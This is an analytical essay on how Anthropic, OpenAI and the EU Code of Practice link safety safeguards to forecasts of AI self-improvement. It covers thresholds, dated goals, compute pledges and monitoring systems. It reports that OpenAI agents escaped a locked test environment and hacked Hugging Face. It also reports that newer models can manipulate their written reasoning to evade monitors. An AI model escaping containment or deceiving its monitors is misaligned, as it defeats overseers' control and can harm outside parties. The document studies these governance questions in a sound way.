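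Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as the point where "we observe or expect" double the previous rate of progress. For the second, it must also be plausible that automating AI research caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

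The words "or expect" mean that a forecast can trigger this duty before Anthropic has measured a doubling. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

A footnote in the policy explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two such years of growth fit into one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 2 × 9 = 18.

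The footnote doesn't divide the 81 between computing power and algorithms, but AI can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories. If computing power still grows only 3-fold, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient within the year. They normally become 3 times as efficient each year, so this would be three years of progress in one. Doubling researchers' output therefore probably wouldn't be enough to reach the threshold.

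Faster growth gives safety teams less warning. At the normal rate of 9-fold growth per year, the sixfold buffer from version 1 would last almost ten months, and the ASL-3 safeguards took seven months or more. If growth accelerated to 81-fold per year, the buffer would last less than five months, so a company that waited for a test result before building this kind of safeguard could finish more than two months late.

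Under a condition added in the July revision, the new rate must be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without much help from AI, as well as double the rate it would otherwise expect. For example, normal progress might slow, perhaps because chips become scarce, so that effective compute would grow only 3-fold in a year without AI researchers but 9-fold with them. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, because 9-fold is no faster than before the slowdown. Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue at the same pace instead of running away. That's a sensible way to define a runaway process, but it means that a chip shortage could hide how much of the research AI is doing.

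### From "not yet" to "we expect it"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) was the first to apply the revised threshold. It covers the company's models as of July 15, one week after the revision took effect. According to a story on the investing platform Webull, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were reaching their ceiling and no longer registered improvements.

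*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one test that models had not yet maxed out. Anthropic took technical problems that its staff had already solved, removed the ones an earlier model could handle reliably, and measured how often newer models could find the root cause. Its strongest internal model, "Model 2", scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The report also mentions engineers who thought Claude might be able to replace junior employees within several months.

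The report contains little other forecasting. It deals mainly with risks from existing models, and Mowshowitz wished it had projected the risks from future ones and said whether Anthropic was on pace to handle them. It does describe the scenario Anthropic fears most, in which AI research accelerates itself and effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. Anthropic calls the doubling threshold a potential early warning of this. At the footnote's 9-fold baseline, a thousandfold gain is slightly more than three years of normal progress in one year, and a ten-billionfold gain is about ten and a half. The early warning therefore comes at two years' worth of progress per year and the feared range starts at about three, which is a small gap if progress is already accelerating.

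The warning may also have come late. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, got extensive access to private information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the previous report's conclusion but found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it.

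Anthropic's position then changed within days. In early November, it wrote in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. It also disclosed that it had once failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's news briefing *Anthropic* (2026). On November 10, it announced that it had reached the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

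One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not believe the model had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company expects its research to go.

This is a very clear example of a forecast trigger, and it shows the main advantage of the design. If Anthropic can fail to notice an acceleration while it is happening, a rule that applies only after the acceleration is observed will take effect too late. The trigger's usefulness also depends on what actions it sets off.

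Anthropic's November finding that it had reached the threshold changed less than one might hope. The measures that Anthropic plans for this threshold were mostly under way already. The policy does require an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers "highly capable" models, but it defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November finding was about expected progress, and the company had just written that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic has reached the threshold but has no highly capable models, so it does not yet have to get an outside review. METR's review suggests that Anthropic is willing to do more than this literal reading requires, but a regulator copying the rule should still make sure that an expectation triggers the same duties as a test result.

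One benefit of these weak duties is that they gave Anthropic little reason to delay the finding by skewing its forecast. The company may even gain from an early finding if investors read the warning as good news about the product.

Mowshowitz doubts that thresholds like this strictly bind companies. He expects a company to change the threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to act responsibly when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He objects because the original idea was to agree in advance on what would happen, so that nobody had to trust a company's judgment during a rush to release.

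### Did the safeguards keep up with the forecast?

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* connects a forecast to a list of preparations. The company considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and it expects to have achieved most of its safety goals by then. This comes close to meeting the standard in the consistency argument, since the company gives a date and names what it wants to have ready. It doesn't give a probability, but "plausible" suggests a fairly low one, which makes the deadline cautious.

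The table shows the main goals as they stood after an update on October 19, 2026, about three weeks before Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Achieved early |
| First phase of "moonshot" security research | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
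| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Strengthen security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Check that models follow Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how they should behave | None | Retired in its current form |

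Anthropic met the first goal. It compared an automated system with the human testers it pays to find holes in its biological weapons safeguards. Across 24 combinations of 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the humans had taken weeks or months. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of old goals, shows that the company had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so it was too pessimistic about its own safety work.

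Security looks less reassuring, because Anthropic expects to need strong protection by early 2027 but its broadest security goal isn't due until July 2027. The Roadmap doesn't list that goal among the things due by early 2027, so Anthropic isn't contradicting itself. But it is planning for a gap of several months in which it could have AI that transforms research without the security improvements it wants. Mowshowitz notes that the company still protects its model weights only to the ASL-3 standard, which does not aim to stop nation-states.

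Anthropic's work on isolated networks shows the problem of lead time even more directly. Computers with no outside connection are much harder to steal from, but in May 2026 Anthropic was skeptical that such networks would be feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". By its own estimates, the safeguard would take longer to develop than the capability. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its estimate for the safeguard may have been too pessimistic.

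The retired goal concerns alignment, which matters a great deal if AI will help build its successors. Anthropic had respectable reasons for retiring it. The company had achieved much of what it wanted, and an extra check on its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It is now considering which goals would be more useful. But it had not set a replacement with a target date when it announced that it expected research to accelerate dramatically.

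Anthropic faces no penalty beyond embarrassment if it misses a Roadmap goal. It says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't meet it, and it deserves credit for listing every change in public. Outsiders can see that the moonshot deadline moved by four and a half months and that the company's stated reason was prioritizing broader security work, which is more information than most forecasts provide.

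### Anthropic's record as a forecaster

If safeguards are going to depend on Anthropic's forecasts, the accuracy of its past forecasts matters. The company and its leaders have made enough predictions with dates attached to begin checking how accurate they have been.

In a March 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all code within twelve. The first prediction came due in September 2025 at the latest, and the second in March 2026.

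Both of Amodei's predictions were too early, even for Anthropic. In June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". He never specified whose code he meant, and the predictions were presumably further off for programmers in general. But a forecast of little change would have been much less accurate. Predicting too early is a fairly harmless error when setting a safety deadline, because anyone who had prepared on Amodei's schedule would have been ready before they needed to be.

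The prediction to the White House is harder to score. Anthropic defined powerful AI partly as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and the period it predicted is still under way. In August 2026, the company still thought its models couldn't fully replace its own researchers, which counts against the forecast, but by November it expected progress to double. Its May 2026 roadmap update had also given a looser date, saying that powerful AI "may be developed" within one to two years, which could mean as late as May 2028.

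Other predictions have later deadlines. In May 2026, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark put the chance of fully autonomous AI R&D by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). His forecast is unusually useful because it includes a probability. In September, Amodei warned about the next 6 to 12 months, a period that ends between March and September 2027.

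| Forecast | Made | Anthropic's safeguards at the time | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | March 2025 | ASL-2, with a promise to stop if safeguards fell behind | Missed |
| AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2025 | The same | Missed |
| Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | The same | Window still open |
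| Over 60% chance of fully autonomous AI R&D by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | ASL-3 for the strongest models, no promise to stop | Not yet due |
| Warning about the next 6 to 12 months | September 2026 | The same | Not yet due |

Two missed predictions from one conversation are far too few to say how reliable Anthropic is, or whether it tends to be early.

When Anthropic's leaders made the first three forecasts, the RSP did not tie its safeguards to them. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic now uses stronger safeguards than it did in March 2025, and the AI it expects is much closer, but it promises less about what it will do if its safeguards aren't strong enough for that AI.

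### The argument that no company can slow down alone

Anthropic's main defense of this change is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced systems. This could leave the world less safe. Anthropic admitted in versions 3.0 and 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

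*When AI Builds Itself*, a report that Anthropic published in June 2026, applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Clark and Marina Favaro, the company's head of internal research, wrote the report, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They said that AI capable of building its own successors had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) reported that they supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

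The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he didn't think Anthropic's warning was a genuine call to slow down and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. OpenAI objected on different grounds, arguing in a report published the same week that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

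Others disagree with Anthropic's assessment of the danger. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, disputes the claim that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, Anthropic is preparing for something that won't happen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues instead that the company understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

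The collective action argument has some merit, because a single company might do more good by staying in the race than by leaving it to others. But every company can make the same argument, including the reckless ones, and if they all accept it, none will stop. This makes it a better argument for binding rules than for weaker promises. Anthropic seems to agree, since it writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers.

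Anthropic also retained a narrower promise to delay development and deployment in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The promise does not cover the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind.

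Anthropic's duty to wait now depends on a forecast of its competitors' abilities. It has to judge how soon OpenAI or a Chinese lab could match it, with much less information than it has about its own models. It also has an incentive to conclude that they're close, because then it wouldn't have to wait. A neutral body would judge this better than any of the competitors.

The argument is weaker against a duty to prepare. Stopping gives rivals time to catch up, whereas building a safeguard early mostly takes money and staff. If Anthropic had set an earlier deadline for the security improvements now due in July 2027, it would have had fewer engineers for other work, but it wouldn't have had to halt anything. If a company really can't stop when it reaches a dangerous ability, it has even more reason to prepare beforehand.

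Anthropic's latest decisions also suggest that one company can slow down by itself, at least for a while. When the August report came out, Axios reported that the company was keeping its strongest model internal but wasn't slowing development broadly (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

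Amodei doesn't regard this as a change of principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants to slow development instead, and proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to take the November steps and does not prevent the company from reversing them if a rival pulls ahead.

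## OpenAI's dated goals and the safety resources promised with them

In July 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, "could arrive this decade" and could lead to human extinction. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system, so it set up a team to solve the problem within four years. In the same announcement, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (the computing power used to train and run AI models) to this work.

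OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. It has since set dates for automating its own research and hopes the automated researcher will help solve the problem the team was working on.

### The Superalignment pledge

The four-year deadline was fairly consistent with the forecast. Counted from July 2023, it fell in July 2027, two and a half years before the end of 2029, so the safety work would have time to spare if superintelligence came late in the decade. But OpenAI didn't say how likely an earlier arrival was, so nobody could work out whether four years was short enough.

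Promising compute was also a sensible way to back OpenAI's plan, which required a lot of it. OpenAI wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on aligning more capable systems. To train this researcher, OpenAI would use AI systems to help people judge work they can't reliably judge alone. It would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

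This promise is the closest an AI company has come to matching its safety effort to its own forecast. Anthropic's later roadmap also sets dated safety goals against an expected date for powerful AI, but those goals are projects, and a company has some freedom to decide when a project is "broadly achieved". A promise to devote a fifth of its compute leaves no such freedom, provided everyone knows what total the fifth is measured against.

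The team produced useful research but came nowhere near solving the problem of how people could supervise a superintelligence. In its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, it simulated that problem by having a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability. OpenAI also started a $10 million grant program for outside researchers.

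In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company folded the team's work into other research groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune (2024) then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the compute OpenAI promised.

The people who gave this account were anonymous, and it doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. The company had promised the compute for solving the alignment problem and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

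It is also unclear how much compute OpenAI had promised. Suppose that in July 2023 it had enough machines to supply 100 units of compute a year, and that this supply then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. The table shows three ways to read the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of the total | Share in the fourth year |
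|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of one year's supply in 2023, spread over four years | 20 units | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% of the 2023 supply, every year | 80 units | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI obtains | 300 units | 20% | 20% |

The words "secured to date" count against the most generous reading, unless OpenAI had already signed contracts for most of its future machines. They don't settle which of the other two readings is right, but on either one, the share of compute for safety shrinks as the company grows. That share shouldn't shrink if the danger grows with the company's compute.

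Even a precise number would have been hard to enforce, because the pledge included no yearly schedule or public accounts and gave no outsider a right to demand the compute. OpenAI used the pledge to recruit, since the same announcement invited top machine learning researchers to apply. A researcher who took the job because of the promised compute would have had a good moral complaint but probably a weak legal one.

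OpenAI can measure how it allocates computing power. In September 2026, it published the weekly change in the computing power it gave to one class of models, to a tenth of a percentage point. A company that keeps such records could promise a fixed share of each quarter's compute to a defined list of safety projects and have an outside auditor confirm it. People would still disagree about which projects count as safety, but they would be working from the same total.

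### Did OpenAI build its research intern?

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by 2028. Altman said the company was internally "tracking toward" both, as Bellan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025).

OpenAI says it met the intern goal on time, but Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI made that assessment itself. OpenAI's definition of an intern covers well-defined research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

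The evidence shows a big change in how OpenAI works. Before June 2026, its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. But these figures mostly measure how much the company uses its agents, and it could use them heavily even if their work was no better than a mediocre intern's.

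OpenAI's data on success are more relevant but incomplete. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed real tasks, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The figure OpenAI highlights for human intervention covers tasks of four to eight hours, well short of "a few days". High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

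Even if the claim is fair by OpenAI's own definition, it is weak evidence that the company is on course to meet its March 2028 goal. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could choose research questions and run experiments with less human input, and choosing the questions was the part of the job that OpenAI's agents still did least.

### The goals and the safety thresholds

OpenAI's goals describe progress in terms of interns and researchers, while the duties in its *Preparedness Framework* depend on the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for self-improvement. To apply the framework to the goals, a reader must first work out which threshold each goal corresponds to.

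An intern sounds less capable than the mid-career engineer in the High threshold for self-improvement, but OpenAI's researchers now have several agents working at once, and three interns might be worth one engineer. OpenAI's post announcing that it had met its goal doesn't compare the intern with that threshold, so readers can't tell from it whether meeting the goal brings any new duties.

The 2028 goal is closer to Critical, which OpenAI defines as either an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist or a speedup, sustained for several months, in which a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example of the speedup is a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

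An agent that does better science than OpenAI's best staff would fit the first definition even if humans supervised it. Whether March 2028 is also a target date for reaching Critical therefore depends on how good the automated researcher is, which the term "automated AI researcher" doesn't specify.

Still, the two goals suggest how long OpenAI expects to have to develop the safeguards it leaves until after High. If the intern roughly corresponds to High and the researcher to Critical, it would have 18 months, from September 2026 to March 2028. Any safeguard for fully automated research that takes longer than that to develop should have been under way before OpenAI announced its intern. OpenAI could make this estimate more precise by saying which threshold it expects each system to reach.

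The framework also leaves OpenAI room to relax its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 revision OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes the framework as "a living document". According to Kahn, Pachocki now wants such frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors and government agencies to enforce them. That would help only if the law also limits how a company can rewrite its framework as it nears a threshold.

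### A wrong forecast and a rewritten framework

OpenAI began a rewrite in August 2026, partly because of a forecast that had gone badly wrong.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its next models could pose a "high" risk. This is close to a duty triggered by a forecast, because OpenAI was acting on what a model might do before it had tested the model.

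Yet in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

At the time, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. This saves money when the company judges the risk correctly, but if it underestimates a model's risk, it won't be watching that model. A rule that ties safeguards to a developer's forecast has the same weakness, so it needs a minimum level of protection that applies however harmless the developer expects a model to be.

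OpenAI has since raised that minimum. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol uses tools during an evaluation or during reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

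The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the agents it monitors. It doesn't fulfil the Superalignment pledge, because the pledge was for research on controlling future models and the monitoring is of current ones. But it is a better design for a safety budget. If OpenAI runs ten times as many agents, it has to do about ten times as much monitoring, whereas a share of its 2023 compute stays the same size.

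OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) called it the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI said in a newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that it had not paused all research, training or products.

OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7. According to the company's own figures, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week in the training work it analyzed. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall, so total use fell by only about 2%. Restricting one dangerous model can be worthwhile in itself, but this restriction gave OpenAI's safety researchers little extra time relative to the rest of the company.

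The rewrite has moved OpenAI toward safeguards that apply at each stage of a model's life. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to become *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies make. It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

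By November, OpenAI had more of these safeguards in place. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* groups them into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

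These changes suit an automated researcher better than the 2025 framework. Under that framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, but an automated researcher could do its most important work inside OpenAI without ever being released. A review before internal use covers that case. Because every frontier model has to go through the stages, OpenAI can't avoid a review by predicting that a model will be harmless.

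The stages don't solve the problem of lead time, though, because a review can only establish that a safeguard is missing, and building one takes time. If OpenAI reaches March 2028 with an automated researcher and no reliable way to monitor it, the review should keep OpenAI from using it. Pachocki has warned that monitoring is getting harder, because the newest models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes do complex tasks without writing any.

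It is also unclear who at OpenAI will be looking that far ahead. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company did agree that its Superalignment team was gone.

OpenAI has also proposed shared rules that would require all developers to show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company hasn't said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

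### When Microsoft's money depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave a capability milestone financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it.

Each company therefore had a reason, unrelated to what the AI could do, to prefer a different date for declaring AGI. If OpenAI declared it early, it could keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its largest investor, which gained from every year of delay.

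OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the AGI milestone less subjective. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but this threshold would be a bad trigger for a safeguard because an AI could be very dangerous long before it was that profitable.

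In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the consequences of a verified declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI still had a reason to want an early date and Microsoft a late one, but neither could settle the matter just by asserting that AGI had or had not arrived.

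OpenAI announced the new agreement on the day it completed its corporate restructuring. Altman gave his dates for the intern and the researcher the same day, as Bellan noted. The company thus accepted outside verification of a milestone that affected Microsoft's income, while setting two milestones of much more interest to the public that it would verify itself. Microsoft got a panel because it had a contract and a lot to lose. The public also has a lot to lose if an AI researcher arrives before its safeguards, but it has no contract, so a regulator would have to insist on a panel.

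In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, ending the panel's role in the payments. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 whatever progress its technology makes, up to a total cap, and as far as the published terms show, they no longer depend on anyone declaring AGI. Microsoft has a nonexclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

Two well-advised companies thus ended up choosing a calendar date over a judgment about capability. That makes sense for dividing revenue, because if 2030 turns out to be the wrong year, one company just gets more money than it should have. A fixed date is riskier for a safeguard, since the capability it guards against can arrive first. A regulator could use a calendar date as a backstop, requiring the safeguard by that date or when a test or forecast triggers it, whichever is earlier.

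### Why OpenAI says its goals aren't forecasts

Altman warned in 2025 that OpenAI might totally fail to meet its goals for automated research. He wrote that he was announcing them anyway because the potential impact was so large that transparency was in the public interest.

Warning the public that an automated researcher may be coming is a fair reason to publish a goal without vouching for its date. It is also a reason to publish the odds, because the public needs to know whether OpenAI thinks the chance of having one by March 2028 is 10% or 70%. OpenAI can hardly say that it is "tracking toward" a date, or making strong progress, without any view on whether it will meet that date.

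Funding a goal also makes it more likely to be met. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, first among the company's three main goals. Builders' completion dates are goals too, and they often slip, but a fire department should still plan around the date a new tower is due to open.

OpenAI attached the same kind of caution to its safety goal in 2023, when it wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" at Superalignment. The two disclaimers should have opposite effects on planning. Preparing for an automated researcher that OpenAI fails to build would waste some money, but because OpenAI may also fail to solve alignment, it needs more safeguards, more time or a slower schedule for the researcher.

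If each goal had an independent 50% chance of being met by March 2028, there would be a 25% chance of having an automated researcher without a solution to alignment. The real figure could be lower, because an automated researcher might help with alignment, or higher, because alignment may be the harder problem.

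## The EU Code of Practice: forecasts required by a regulator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies for some of what OpenAI's dated goals leave out. A company that builds the most advanced models has to estimate when it will reach the next level of dangerous ability, justify the estimate, and give it to a regulator. But the code doesn't tie the date to any safeguard, and the public may never see the estimate.

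### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which for now means models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explains that these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties don't explicitly include forecasting.

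The forecasting rule comes from the code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign and follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They don't get immunity, because under the code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

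The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting rule and applies only to companies with systemic-risk models. Meta, which said in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act if they put systemic-risk models on the EU market, but they can show compliance in other ways, without having to forecast.

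The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

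### From risk tiers to a date

The code requires each company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which is the EU's version of a frontier safety framework. In Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), of the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what the company must forecast. The process has four steps:

1. The company defines *systemic risk tiers*, which are levels of risk based at least partly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
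2. It identifies the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached.
3. It estimates when it will "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds that tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.
4. It justifies the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

A company must define tiers for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must therefore make at least four forecasts. For any other systemic risk, it can use a different kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable, and then it doesn't need to give a date.

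In the second step, the framework also has to take into account models that a company is developing or using itself, so a powerful model that only its own staff can use should count.

This is a big improvement on most public forecasts. The company has to name a measurable ability, and it can't dismiss the estimate as one executive's opinion, because the framework must go through the company's approval process. The main gap is that "reasonably foresee" doesn't specify a probability. One company could give the date by which it sees a 10% chance of reaching the next tier, and another the date by which it sees a 50% chance. A range such as "12 to 48 months" with no probability attached also seems to satisfy the rule.

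The company's choice of tiers also affects the date. Suppose a developer expects its models to handle eight-hour hacking jobs in six months and forty-hour jobs in eighteen. Its estimate would be six months if it set its next tier at eight hours, but eighteen months if it set the tier at forty, even though its expectations hadn't changed. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader complaint of this kind, that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions over which it has little power. CSET still sees an advantage in the tiers, because companies must define them in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance for risk just before a release. But that protection depends on how strictly companies are limited in rewriting their frameworks, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before releasing the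 model that needed it.

The rule also covers only the next tier. Suppose a company expects to reach its next tier 6 months from now and the following tier 15 months from now, and the safeguard for the later tier takes 12 months to build. If the company starts building today, it will finish three months early. But the rule doesn't cover the later tier until the company reaches the earlier one, and a company that waits until then to start will finish three months late.

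### Forecasting the trends behind the estimate

Under Measure 3.1, companies must gather model-independent information about each risk. One suggested method is to forecast general trends, such as how efficient algorithms will become and how much computing power, data and energy will be available. The suggested methods are examples, so companies can choose others.

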